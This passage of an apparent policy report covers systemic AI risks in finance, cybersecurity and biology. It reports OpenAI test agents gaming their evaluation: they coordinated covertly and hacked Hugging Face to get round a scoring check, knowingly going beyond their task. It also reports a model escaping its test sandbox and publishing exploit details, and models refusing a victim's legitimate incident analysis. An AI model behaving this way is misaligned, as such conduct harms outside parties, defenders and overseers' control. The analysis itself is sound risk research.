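A supervisor might hope to detect the danger by checking whether agents make similar forecasts. Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, argue that this check could miss it. In their model an agent works in two stages. It first turns raw market data into a list of features, called its representation, and then gives each feature a weight to produce a forecast:

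forecast = θ · h(S),

where S is the state of the market, h(S) the list of features and θ the weights.

Two agents might share features that capture price trends and volatility but not which banks have lent to each other. If one gives more weight to trends and the other to volatility, their forecasts will differ on most days. But if a bank fails and the danger depends only on who had lent to it, both agents will miss it because neither has a feature for that. Qiu and Han call this a common blind spot. If the shared features come from a popular AI model, an update to that model may move the blind spot without removing it.

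They prove that the distance between two agents' forecasts can be no larger than

C₁ × (difference in weights) + C₂ × (distance between representations),

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. As representations converge, the second term shrinks and the agents have less room to disagree. The first term remains, however, so agents with the same features and very different weights could still disagree widely. The inequality sets a maximum for disagreement but doesn't prove that agents will in fact agree.

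In the model, danger could also build up while markets are calm. Agents with similar representations tend to trade in the same direction, which produces smooth price trends and low measured volatility. Without trading costs, each agent would hold an amount equal to its forecast divided by the product of its risk aversion and the variance of returns, so halving the variance would double the position. The full model includes trading costs, which slow these adjustments, so large positions accumulate gradually. A shock then raises measured variance for all the agents at once, and they cut their positions together.

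Qiu and Han expect fragility to rise sharply at some point before the agents become identical. Differences in weights, risk aversion and speed of learning would protect the market at first, but not once the distance between the agents' representations fell below a certain threshold. If they are right, a regulator who waited until all firms used the same system would act too late.

This threshold is still a hypothesis. The paper proposes to test it by comparing two simulated populations whose forecasts differ by the same average amount, to within 5%, but whose representations are much closer in one population than in the other. Both would face a calm period and then a series of large shocks. If the hypothesis is right, the two markets will look alike until the shocks arrive, and then the one with more similar representations will suffer more. The paper describes this test in detail but contains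 no results from it.

### What language models did in a simulated market

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) provide more direct evidence. They gave three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a position in a single stock and recorded how they traded it. All three sold the whole position after one fake headline. They also sold after reading a false press release from 2000 that evidently fooled human investors too, since it wiped $2.2 billion off the value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes.

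Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market with hundreds of agents that followed the recorded decisions. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run. Each agent sold everything in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle, before the market could absorb them. Another experiment, which involved no deception, started with a 9.2% fall, the size of the 2010 crash. Adding 400 agents of a type that sells when prices fall deepened the fall to 17.3%.

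The simulation included the trading pause that American exchanges now apply to individual large stocks, but the pause did not start in any of 300 runs with a fake headline. In real markets, it normally begins after a price has been stuck at the edge of its permitted range for 15 seconds, so a very fast crash could be over first. Two other safeguards together removed both the headline crash and the extra fall, and the result held in 15 variations of the experiment. One freezes an agent's orders without waiting for the language model to respond, and the other enforces a strict loss limit outside the model.

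Published designs for trading agents seldom include such safeguards. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs, and none described a halt that bypasses the language model. Code was available for seven, and none of those enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. However, the seven also lacked the part that sends orders to a market. A firm would have to build that part before trading with one of them, and could put the limits there. The review is therefore better evidence about research prototypes than about the systems banks run.

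More capable models would not necessarily make the market safer, even though they might recognise more hoaxes. Wang and Saxena cite a simulation by Ross and colleagues in which language-model traders mispriced assets together after reading the same misleading commentary, and the more capable models acted more alike.

None of these simulations can show how likely a crash is in a live market, because the result depends on how much of the trading the agents do, and nobody has good figures for that. Wang and Saxena report that the retail broker Robinhood had more than 150,000 accounts for AI trading agents by September 2026. That is far more than 400, but small accounts might hardly affect the price of a large company's shares. A simulation also needs assumptions about who buys when prices fall. In a real crash, an investor who sees a strange price might call a colleague and decide to buy, or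 might panic. The experiments do establish that current models can make the same bad trade at the same time, and that ordinary software limits can contain the damage.

### Reasons for calm

Financial firms have different goals, so the same information need not lead to the same trade. A pension fund that must keep 60% of its money in shares has to buy more after share prices fall. A life insurer that plans to hold a bond for thirty years may be able to ignore a brief fall in its price. Even if both use the same AI model as a hedge fund, their instructions differ. Firms are more likely to make the same trades if their instructions are also similar, for example to sell once losses reach a certain level.

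AI agents can also supply liquidity. *Liquidity-Based Audit of AI and Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (Aldridge, 2026) shows how to tell which strategies do. A strategy provides liquidity if it buys as prices fall and sells as they rise, and uses it up if it does the reverse. For simple (linear) strategies, an auditor can work this out from past trades and prices without seeing the code. In Aldridge's model, when the demand for liquidity exceeds the supply, the loss grows with the square of the number of correlated strategies, so ten times as many could cause a hundred times the loss.

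Liquidity also tends to disappear when people need it most. Aldridge's estimate of the gap between buying and selling prices for American shares rose from 0.90% to 2.52% during the COVID-19 crisis of spring 2020. Both human and automated market makers may leave a falling market, as many did in the flash crash. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November 2026 that autonomous trading agents could threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Hall also said the agents might collude.

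Circuit breakers are a stronger reason for calm, but they do not cover every market. A five-second pause was enough to stop the fall in 2010, and American exchanges now also halt all share trading when the S&P 500 falls by 7%. Currencies and most government bonds trade largely between dealers, so no single exchange can halt trading in them. Closing one country's market can also push sellers into another.

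Human approval works well when there is time for it. A firm could let an agent make small trades on its own but require a person to approve any sale above, say, $10 million. In a fast-falling market, though, a firm that waits for approval gets a worse price, so it is under pressure to drop the requirement. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a central banking forum in June 2026 that relying on a person to oversee every action is "unlikely to be realistic" (*Agents of change*, 2026). Staff may also lack the means to intervene. Wang and Saxena cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of American banks had no way to switch off an AI model in an emergency or no procedure for reporting its failures.

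Firms had not yet handed much trading over to AI agents by late 2026, which was probably the best reason for calm. Seers (2026) cites a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey which found that 52% of finance firms were already using agentic AI. But Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, and warned that this could change quickly. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, considers "bounded autonomy" the most plausible near-term outcome, where agents assist, monitor or trade within tight limits while people make the main decisions. This judgement is based on a conceptual model, and competition between firms could prove it wrong.

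### What supervisors had done by late 2026

On 10 June 2026 the FSB published a consultation on the responsible use of AI in finance, open for comments until 22 July. It proposed twelve sound practices. According to the law firm Linklaters, four concern a firm's general governance of AI, and the other eight cover matters such as choosing a model, managing data, human oversight and dependence on suppliers. The FSB said the practices were not meant as an international standard, but Linklaters expects that supervisors may come to use them as a benchmark. The finished set went to the G20 in October.

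The practices should help a firm avoid an accident like Knight's. They are less suited to preventing another flash crash, because they mostly concern a firm's own systems. The practice on suppliers covers concentration risk, but a bank could follow all twelve and still not know whether its competitors' agents would sell at the same moment as its own.

In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests, so that firms would be ready if AI caused a market shock. It also accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected that description in April. Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable but did not promise a separate one for AI. The Bank was instead analysing scenarios for AI's wider economic effects, adding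 AI to its tests of cyber and operational resilience, and working on simulations of herding by trading agents, according to the letter. Breeden also said that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would pose a systemic risk, though the risk could grow rapidly.

The herding simulations come closest to what the committee wanted. The Bank is developing them with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The experiment, called Project Logos, is meant to show which design features lead agents to herd. Breeden suggested in the June speech that the work could also examine whether agents' goals should take account of public policy, and whether markets need a switch that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

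By the end of November 2026, the Bank of England had still not run an AI-specific stress test. It could run one through its system-wide exploratory scenario, an exercise in which banks, insurers and funds say how they would act in a crisis and then respond to one another's choices. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that turmoil caused by AI was one option for the next such exercise, but that the Bank had not decided. The current exercise, on private markets, includes a fall in the value of AI companies, but this tests the effect of bad investments and would reveal little about how AI agents trade.

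Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined in November what could happen when agents at different firms respond to similar information, and that the Bank warned they could amplify volatility and put pressure on liquidity. The Bank also confirmed that its 2027 stress test of operational resilience would include frontier AI. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes this as a test of how firms would cope with sophisticated cyber incidents and the resulting disruption, so it would not show whether trading agents would all sell at once.

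Other authorities were also still gathering information. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, included a special feature on AI adoption, and its foreword warned about heavy reliance on a few outside suppliers. Wang and Saxena report that Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC chair 13 questions in June about herding and correlated decisions by AI trading agents.

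## AI agents that attack, and software that everyone shares

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website distributes AI models and datasets to developers around the world. Nobody had told the agents to do this. Hundreds of them worked together for days, and OpenAI did not trace the attack to them until a week after it ended. No large loss followed, but a comparable attack on software that banks, hospitals and governments share could do far more damage.

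### How the agents came to attack Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing AI agents' ability to hack software. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI (2026) had relaxed the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone.

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later investigated the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The recorded reasoning of those agents shows that they recognised the attack was outside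 their assigned task and joined in anyway.

The hundreds of agents that attacked an outside company seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked the company to get round this check, which OpenAI had not actually included.

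The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. It wound down on 12 July when many of the agents' runs ended, for reasons investigators could not establish, and stopped on 13 July when Hugging Face cut off access. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. On 19 July, an internal alert led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI later conceded that some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

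Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, and the company limited what they examined. They did not assess how far the compromise extended, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or whether the agents had attacked other targets. They also did not examine similar behaviour during training since May or a later breach of OpenAI's own systems. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had withdrawn from use. They had about 1,300 extremely long records to review, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their account of what the attacking agents did is detailed, but it leaves open whether those agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

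### What kept the loss small

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes limited damage. The intruders reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that they had altered its public models and datasets, and its published software was clean. OpenAI found that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. It reported no effect on its own customers' data or products, but California sued the company over the attack in November.

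To cause a catastrophe, the agents would have had to damage something that many others depend on. Companies run downloaded models on their own machines, so a single malicious change to a popular model could have reached firms in dozens of countries. The agents would also have needed a more destructive goal than a better test score, whether their own or one an operator gave them.

The speed of detection also mattered. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days, but a small bank or hospital with few security staff might have taken months. A few days of disruption would also have done much more harm at a payment system than at a website for developers. Tampering with public models might have required access that the agents never gained, but the other conditions depend more on circumstances than on the agents' skill.

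### How a flaw in shared software is found

In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue that AI threatens financial stability mainly by increasing the scale of attacks, and much less by creating new kinds of attack. They work for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) but wrote in their own names. Banks that have no dealings with each other may still use the same operating system, cloud provider and free code libraries, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one of these can use it against all those banks on the same day.

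Finding such flaws used to require scarce experts and a lot of time. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because of the model's hacking ability. In Anthropic's tests, the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another, in a widely used video program, had gone unnoticed for 16 years despite more than a million automated tests. Adrian and colleagues also report that the model escaped a closed test environment and, without being told to, published details of how to exploit a flaw.

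Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, concluded in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that other developers could therefore expect to reach the same ability without trying. It warned that models trained to look for weaknesses would presumably be even better at hacking.

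Progress since then has been fast. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to the ESRB, models from late 2025 completed 34% of it on average. Adrian and colleagues report that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that by the start of December 2026, two models had solved the institute's hardest test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw.

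### Less time to install the repair

A researcher who finds a serious flaw in software normally tells its maker privately and allows up to 90 days to prepare a repair, or patch. Once a flaw became public, attackers used to need days or weeks to build a working attack, which gave defenders time to test and install the patch. The ESRB reports that frontier models can cut the time needed to build an attack to well under a day. The patch itself helps attackers by showing which part of the software was faulty, so once it is released, users have to install it before attackers can build an attack.

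A simple calculation shows how much the timing matters. Suppose 10,000 financial firms use the same software. Each firm that has not yet installed the patch is equally likely to do so at any moment, and the average wait is ten days. The share of firms still exposed t days after the release is then

e^(−t/10).

If attacks start after 20 days, about 14% of the firms, or 1,350, are still exposed. If they start after six hours, about 98%, or 9,750, are. Even if the industry managed to cut the average wait to two days, 88% of firms would still be exposed after six hours. These figures are invented, but for any realistic waiting time, faster patching helps little if attacks begin within hours.

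Banks also have good reasons to patch slowly. They must test changes to critical systems, and some depend on old software or on suppliers that issue patches late. Adrian and colleagues expect longer delays in poorer countries, where banks often use custom-made programs from small vendors and have fewer security staff. Flaws could therefore stay open longer in countries that are less able to deal with an attack.

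The number of patches is growing as well. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Each patch makes the software safer once installed. But firms usually fix the most severe flaws first, and the ESRB expects this method to fail when too many are severe at once.

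### CrowdStrike, an outage without an attacker

Installing updates faster is also risky, because a faulty update can do as much damage as an attack. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed customers' Windows computers and prevented them from restarting. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals in several countries postponed operations.

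CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff still had to repair many of the affected computers by hand. The ESRB cites estimates that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion. Parametrix, which models cyber losses, put the figure at $5.4 billion excluding Microsoft and expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of it, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. Large companies' policies had high deductibles, and their limits were low compared with what an outage could cost.

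The outage is a useful precedent because a single mistake by one supplier directly stopped work at organisations on several continents on the same morning. It was also mild in some respects, since the supplier wanted to help, the cause was quickly known, and the data on the computers survived. An attacker can destroy data and interfere with repairs, as happened in 2017 when the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. That attack also led to long disputes over insurance wording.

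AI makes a repeat more likely even if no attack succeeds. A bank that expects attacks within hours may install a patch without proper testing. If it waits to test the patch, it stays open to attack. The ESRB sees no way for firms to avoid this trade-off under their current procedures.

### How an outage reaches payments

Banks make many of their payments with money they expect to receive the same day. If a bank is due to receive $2 billion in the morning and send $2 billion in the afternoon, a failure of the payment system in between can leave it unable to pay. The companies waiting for that money may be unable to pay their own suppliers and staff. At first the money is only late and nobody has lost anything, but customers who see payments fail may start a run on the bank.

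Technical faults stopped the Bank of England's main payment system for part of a day in August 2023 and briefly interrupted the euro area's TARGET services in February 2025. Adrian and colleagues worry more about several such failures at once. A central bank can lend to banks that are waiting for money only if its own systems work, so Adrian and colleagues want central banks' emergency plans to cover lending during a cyberattack. They also want simulation exercises to combine the technical failure with its financial effects, such as a shortage of cash or forced sales of assets.

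The ESRB describes three ways in which AI-assisted attacks could harm Europe's financial system. It attaches no probability to any of them.

In the mildest scenario, criminals attack small banks, investment firms and cryptocurrency companies with weak security. Several cryptocurrency firms go bankrupt and one bank fails, but the attacks remain separate events. The wider damage comes when customers move their money to larger banks or to firms outside the EU. Rating agencies then downgrade the smaller banks, which raises their borrowing costs.

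In another scenario, foreign intelligence services use frontier models to break into the systems of most of the EU's large banks and financial authorities within three months. Payments continue as normal and nobody is sure that anything is wrong, while foreign competitors use the stolen information to win business. The losses could be very large over the years, but they would have no specific date or agreed amount, so an insurance claim would be hard to make.

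Only the remaining scenario is catastrophic. A hostile state obtains a frontier model and uses it to prepare an attack on payment and settlement systems. When the state fears discovery, it attacks early, spreads false information to frighten the public, and leaks the model so that criminals can join in. Backup arrangements cannot cope with so many failures at once. The scenario depends on several things going wrong together, including an intelligence failure about the likely targets, and it assumes that EU institutions have no comparable models for defence. Access to such models does differ between countries, but defenders may be better equipped than the scenario assumes.

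### The $3.5 trillion scenario

The best-known estimate of what an attack on payments could cost comes from Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. In their scenario, a cyberattack on a major payments system disrupts business worldwide and costs $3.5 trillion in lost economic output over five years (Lloyd's, 2023). The United States would lose the most, at $1.1 trillion, but about two-thirds of the total would fall on other countries, including $470 billion on China and $200 billion on Japan.

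The $3.5 trillion is the average loss across three versions of the attack. Lloyd's published the losses from the mildest and most extreme versions, but not the loss from the middle one, which must be about $9 trillion to produce that average.

| Severity | Probability | Loss if it happens | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 3.32% | $2.2 trillion | $73 billion |
| Severe | 0.50% | about $9 trillion | about $45 billion |
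| Extreme | 0.12% | $16 trillion | $19 billion |
| Any of the three | 3.94% | $3.5 trillion on average | about $140 billion |

The average gives each version a weight according to its probability:

(3.32 × 2.2 + 0.50 × 9 + 0.12 × 16) / 3.94 ≈ 3.5.

The $3.5 trillion figure is the average cost if an attack of this kind happens. Multiplying it by the total probability of 3.94% gives an expected loss of about $140 billion. The two rarer versions have less than a sixth of the total probability but produce nearly half of the expected loss. Insurers call this a heavy tail, meaning that rare and enormous losses make up much of the expected total.

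It is unclear whether the $140 billion expected loss covers one year or five. The announcement describes the probabilities as chances over the next five years, but it also calls the mildest version a one-in-30-year event, which has a chance of about 3.3% in a single year and 16% over five. Lloyd's *Research methodology* also calls the expected loss the "average annual loss". An insurer setting a premium from the published figures could therefore be wrong by a factor of five. On either reading, the expected loss is far larger than the $9 billion or so that customers worldwide paid for cyber insurance in 2022, though much of the lost output would be of a kind that no policy covers.

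Lloyd's treats its scenarios as aids to thinking about plausible futures, not as predictions. It estimates losses by assuming a shock of a certain size and calculating how far economic growth would fall below forecast, so if the assumed shock is too large, the estimated loss will be too. The probabilities are also judgements, because no attack of this kind has happened to check them against. The work dates from 2023, before AI agents could carry out long attacks by themselves, so it cannot show how much they have increased the risk. It is most useful for its order of magnitude, which suggests that a long failure of payments could cost hundreds of times as much as the CrowdStrike outage.

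### The attacks of autumn 2026

Evidence of AI-assisted attacks by criminals and governments grew quickly in autumn 2026. Software makers had issued patches at a record rate over the summer, but on 22 September *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported no comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were combining agent software built to test a company's own defences with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. Attackers reportedly used one of these agent programs to breach the European Commission in October.

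The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, but they looked for the same things, such as a forgotten password or an unprotected connection. Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during AI companies' security tests over the summer, and that most had also got in by basic means.

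AI mainly changed the cost and persistence of attacks. According to Martin, the NCSC noted that the agents learn from their failures at once and are cheap to run on a large scale. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-backed groups were using the program linked to the European Commission breach. But the tools gave a typical attacker no ability that was not already available. The rise is therefore better evidence of cheaper break-ins than of AI agents doing things human hackers cannot.

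The NCSC's finding is good news for any organisation that follows its advice, but less reassuring for a whole economy, because preventable attacks still succeed against organisations that don't follow it. If 5,000 firms have left the same weakness open, an agent that searches continuously can find them all in a short time, and they will suffer losses at about the same time. In the past, many of them would have escaped because no attacker had time to look.

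The finding also covers only attacks that the NCSC saw. Current tools are easy to detect, but the agency warns that future ones may not be. Good practice cannot fully protect a firm against flaws that have no patch, and Mythos Preview found many of these. However, the attacks of autumn 2026 did not use such flaws on a large scale. The evidence up to early December is much stronger for a rise in ordinary break-ins than for an imminent worldwide outage.

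### Defending with the same tools

AI helped Hugging Face discover the July attack. A language model sorted through the company's security alerts to find the important ones. Other AI agents then analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours, a task that would usually have taken days. Banks already use AI to detect intruders and fraud, and to search their own software for flaws. In principle, defenders have an advantage in that search because they can examine their own code first and fix flaws before anyone else knows about them.

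Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but they refused because the requests contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish a victim from a hacker. The company had to use GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Safeguards that hinder criminals can thus also delay defenders, unless the developer has approved those defenders in advance. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face pre-approved access. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in important software. The ESRB reported, however, that the project had effectively halted after Anthropic cited American export controls.

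Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders in the near term. Ideas for fully automatic defence are not yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker's agent can make a thousand attempts and need only one to work, but a defensive agent that wrongly shuts down a bank's payment server causes the outage it was meant to prevent. If the bank waits for a person to approve the shutdown, the intruder has more time inside. In 2025, intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to others on the same network, according to CrowdStrike figures cited by Adrian and colleagues.

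The ESRB expects defenders to gain the advantage in the long run, as they have with earlier technologies. It gives no date, and its argument depends on people eventually repairing or replacing old and neglected software.

In the meantime, Adrian and colleagues emphasize limiting how far an intruder can get. A bank can divide its network so that someone who breaks into the staff email system cannot reach payments, and it can keep separate backups of its records in case the originals are damaged. These measures are expensive and hard to add to old systems, but unlike a patch, they can limit the damage from a flaw that nobody has discovered yet.

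## AI failures in biology that could end in an outbreak

A biological catastrophe is much harder to cause than a cyberattack, which an AI agent can carry out entirely over a network. For an outbreak to happen, a person or laboratory machine must make or handle a pathogen, and the pathogen must escape and infect someone. But an infection that spreads easily between people will cross borders by itself, and nobody can withdraw or reverse it as they could a software update.

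### Four kinds of failure

Most of the concern is that safeguards will fail and a model will help someone it should have refused. Developers train general-purpose models to refuse dangerous biology requests, and run separate filters to catch what the models let through. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, found in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that this OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refused over 90%. Even at 90%, someone who made ten attempts would have a 65% chance of getting at least one answer if each attempt were independent. Real attempts are not independent, and a provider can close the account of a customer who keeps trying, but it cannot cut off someone who has downloaded the model.

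Real cases are hard to interpret. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted five possible attempts to use Claude in ways that could support biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. Scientists also do such experiments to prepare for pandemics. Anthropic did not take the cases as a sign that AI-assisted attacks were imminent, but it concluded that state actors routinely get around its access controls.

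An AI agent could also direct an automated laboratory to do unsafe work. It might misread its instructions, or pursue its goal past a limit that its operator assumed it would respect, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

Biological design tools, which are specialised AI models trained on biological data, could propose new proteins or whole genomes with properties nobody foresaw. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) points out that these models cannot detect what a user intends and so cannot refuse a request. Researchers have used them to design working viruses that infect bacteria. No published study has shown an AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory, and a dangerous one would need several properties at once, such as spreading easily and evading the immune system.

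Finally, screening software could miss a dangerous order. Companies that make DNA for customers compare orders with lists of known hazards. Chan and colleagues describe research in which this software missed AI-redesigned versions of hazardous proteins. The researchers disclosed the weakness responsibly, and revised software caught far more of them. The revision works only where companies install it, and in 2026 the US Congress was still considering whether to make screening compulsory.

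### From failure to pandemic

Any of these failures would be several steps away from a pandemic. Someone would need the knowledge, materials and laboratory skill to make or alter a pathogen. The pathogen would then have to escape by accident or be released on purpose, and spread from person to person.

AI plausibly helps most with knowledge, because a model can find, combine and explain published research in minutes. It can also advise on later steps, but someone still has to obtain the materials and do the work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that an untrained person's main obstacle in biology is often skill rather than knowledge.

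The chance that one attempt ends in a pandemic is the product of the chances of getting past each step, given success at the steps before it:

P = knowledge × materials × skill × release × transmission.

Suppose, using invented figures, that these chances are 50%, 20%, 5%, 50% and 20%. Their product is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. A model that supplied perfect knowledge would only double this, to 1 in 1,000. A model that raised the chance of success in the laboratory from 5% to 50% would multiply the original figure by ten, to 1 in 200. How much AI adds to the danger therefore depends heavily on whether it helps with the hardest step. AI could also increase the number of people who try, which the formula leaves out.

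Once someone is infected, the disease can spread without any further AI failure. If each infected person infects two others and each round of infection takes five days, one case leads to about 1,000 new infections in the tenth round, after 50 days, and about a million in the twentieth, after 100 days. If one in 1,000 infected people takes an international flight while infectious, the first will probably do so within seven weeks, perhaps before any doctor has recognised a new disease.

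SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* gives pathogens' ability to replicate as one reason to fear biological risks more than cyber risks, although biological harm is harder to cause. A faulty model harms only those who depend on it, whereas a new virus can infect almost anyone because few people are immune. Countries can still slow its spread by finding cases early. Harvard's Belfer Center recommends monitoring wastewater and air nationwide, which could reveal an outbreak before hospitals fill up.

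### High test scores, few finished experiments

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, consists of specialised questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment. According to Chan and colleagues, the leading model, OpenAI's o3, answered 43.8% of them correctly, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own areas. METR (2026) notes that o3 beat 94% of the virologists. A later model, GPT-5.5, scored above every human expert on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge in April 2026.

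These results made it urgent to test whether a beginner with a model could do a virologist's work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The others had only the internet. The tasks represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but they did not involve a dangerous virus.

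Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI reducing the chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

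Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, a larger share of the AI group got that far. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range, 0.74 to 2.62, includes no benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

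The test scores are consistent with the trial's results. A score of 43.8% is high only compared with the virologists' scores, and the model still got more than half of the questions wrong. A beginner may lose a week following a bad answer that an expert might notice. In the trial, the models often gave wrong answers on the task that required the most exact analysis. The AI group also asked for materials sooner than the others but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

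A test also gives the model a well-framed question, whereas a beginner has to work out what to ask. In the study, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because it is easier to copy a technique from a video than from a description. Errors build up over a long procedure, even if the advice on most steps is good. If a beginner gets each of twenty steps right 95% of the time, only 36% of attempts will succeed.

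### What later studies found

The results are very different for work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet, across eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, which supports the view that people don't make full use of a model's abilities.

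The UK's AI Security Institute has reported stronger effects in the laboratory. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, and tested this in a real laboratory. The institute's internal studies also found that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. These results conflict with a simple reading of the 2025 trial, though internal studies are harder to assess than a trial with a public design and data.

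Machines may eventually supply some of the skill that beginners lack. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks that combine biology and software, including writing instructions for laboratory equipment, and the leading models matched or exceeded human experts. One model's instructions ran a laboratory robot, although the robot did one routine job, which is much simpler than running a whole project. If automated laboratories become common and easy to hire, evidence that beginners struggle with laboratory work will matter less.

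Anthropic now restricts its own products because of this danger. It wrote that its Fable 5 model could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning abilities the person could not find elsewhere. Anthropic treats the closely related Mythos 5 as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that Mythos 5 did not reach the higher threshold, which covers new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". These are Anthropic's assessments of its own models, and MCNAIR, which reviewed the equivalent judgment for a later version, encouraged the company to commission independent risk assessments and run more trials with people.

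### The case for doubt, and the reply

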